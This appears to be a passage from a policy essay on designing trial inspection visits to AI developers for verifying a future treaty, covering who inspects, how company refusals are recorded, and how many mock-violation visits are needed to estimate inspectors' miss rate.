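The Pfizer visit shows the risk of sending foreign inspectors to a company in exchange for access elsewhere. The first trial visits to AI developers should involve the company's own government, or a friendly one, and the company should agree on the rules beforehand. Rival states could join as observers once the procedures have worked in a few visits. The organisers should also visit several developers in turn, so that a visit does not make any one of them look suspect.

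A trial has to take place at a company that has competitors and a commercial model to protect. A government computing centre has neither, so a visit there would repeat the American mistake. The trial should also include the rooms and files that the company wants to keep closed. For each refusal, the organisers could record what the company offered instead and whether the visitors found it convincing. If visitors regularly leave more suspicious than they arrived, as they did in the American trial, the substitutes don't work and engineers need to design better ones before a treaty depends on them.

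One trial can't show how often inspectors would miss a violation. Suppose a company agrees to hide a harmless mock violation, such as an unreported training run, before each visit. If the inspectors find it ten times out of ten, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Bringing that limit down to 10 percent takes 29 successes in a row. Some visits should have no mock violation, to measure how often the inspectors raise a false alarm. Thirty or forty visits is a lot for one company but manageable for half a dozen, particularly if some of the checks are remote.

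The five requests in the FAS and PhRMA paper would mostly apply to AI too. Developers could approve the declarations about their own sites, comment on the choice of inspectors and hold them to commercial secrecy agreements. The request to let the site manager control access needs a limit. A company's security chief could decide what the inspectors see, as long as the inspectors record every refusal and more than an agreed number of refusals automatically triggers a second visit by a different team.
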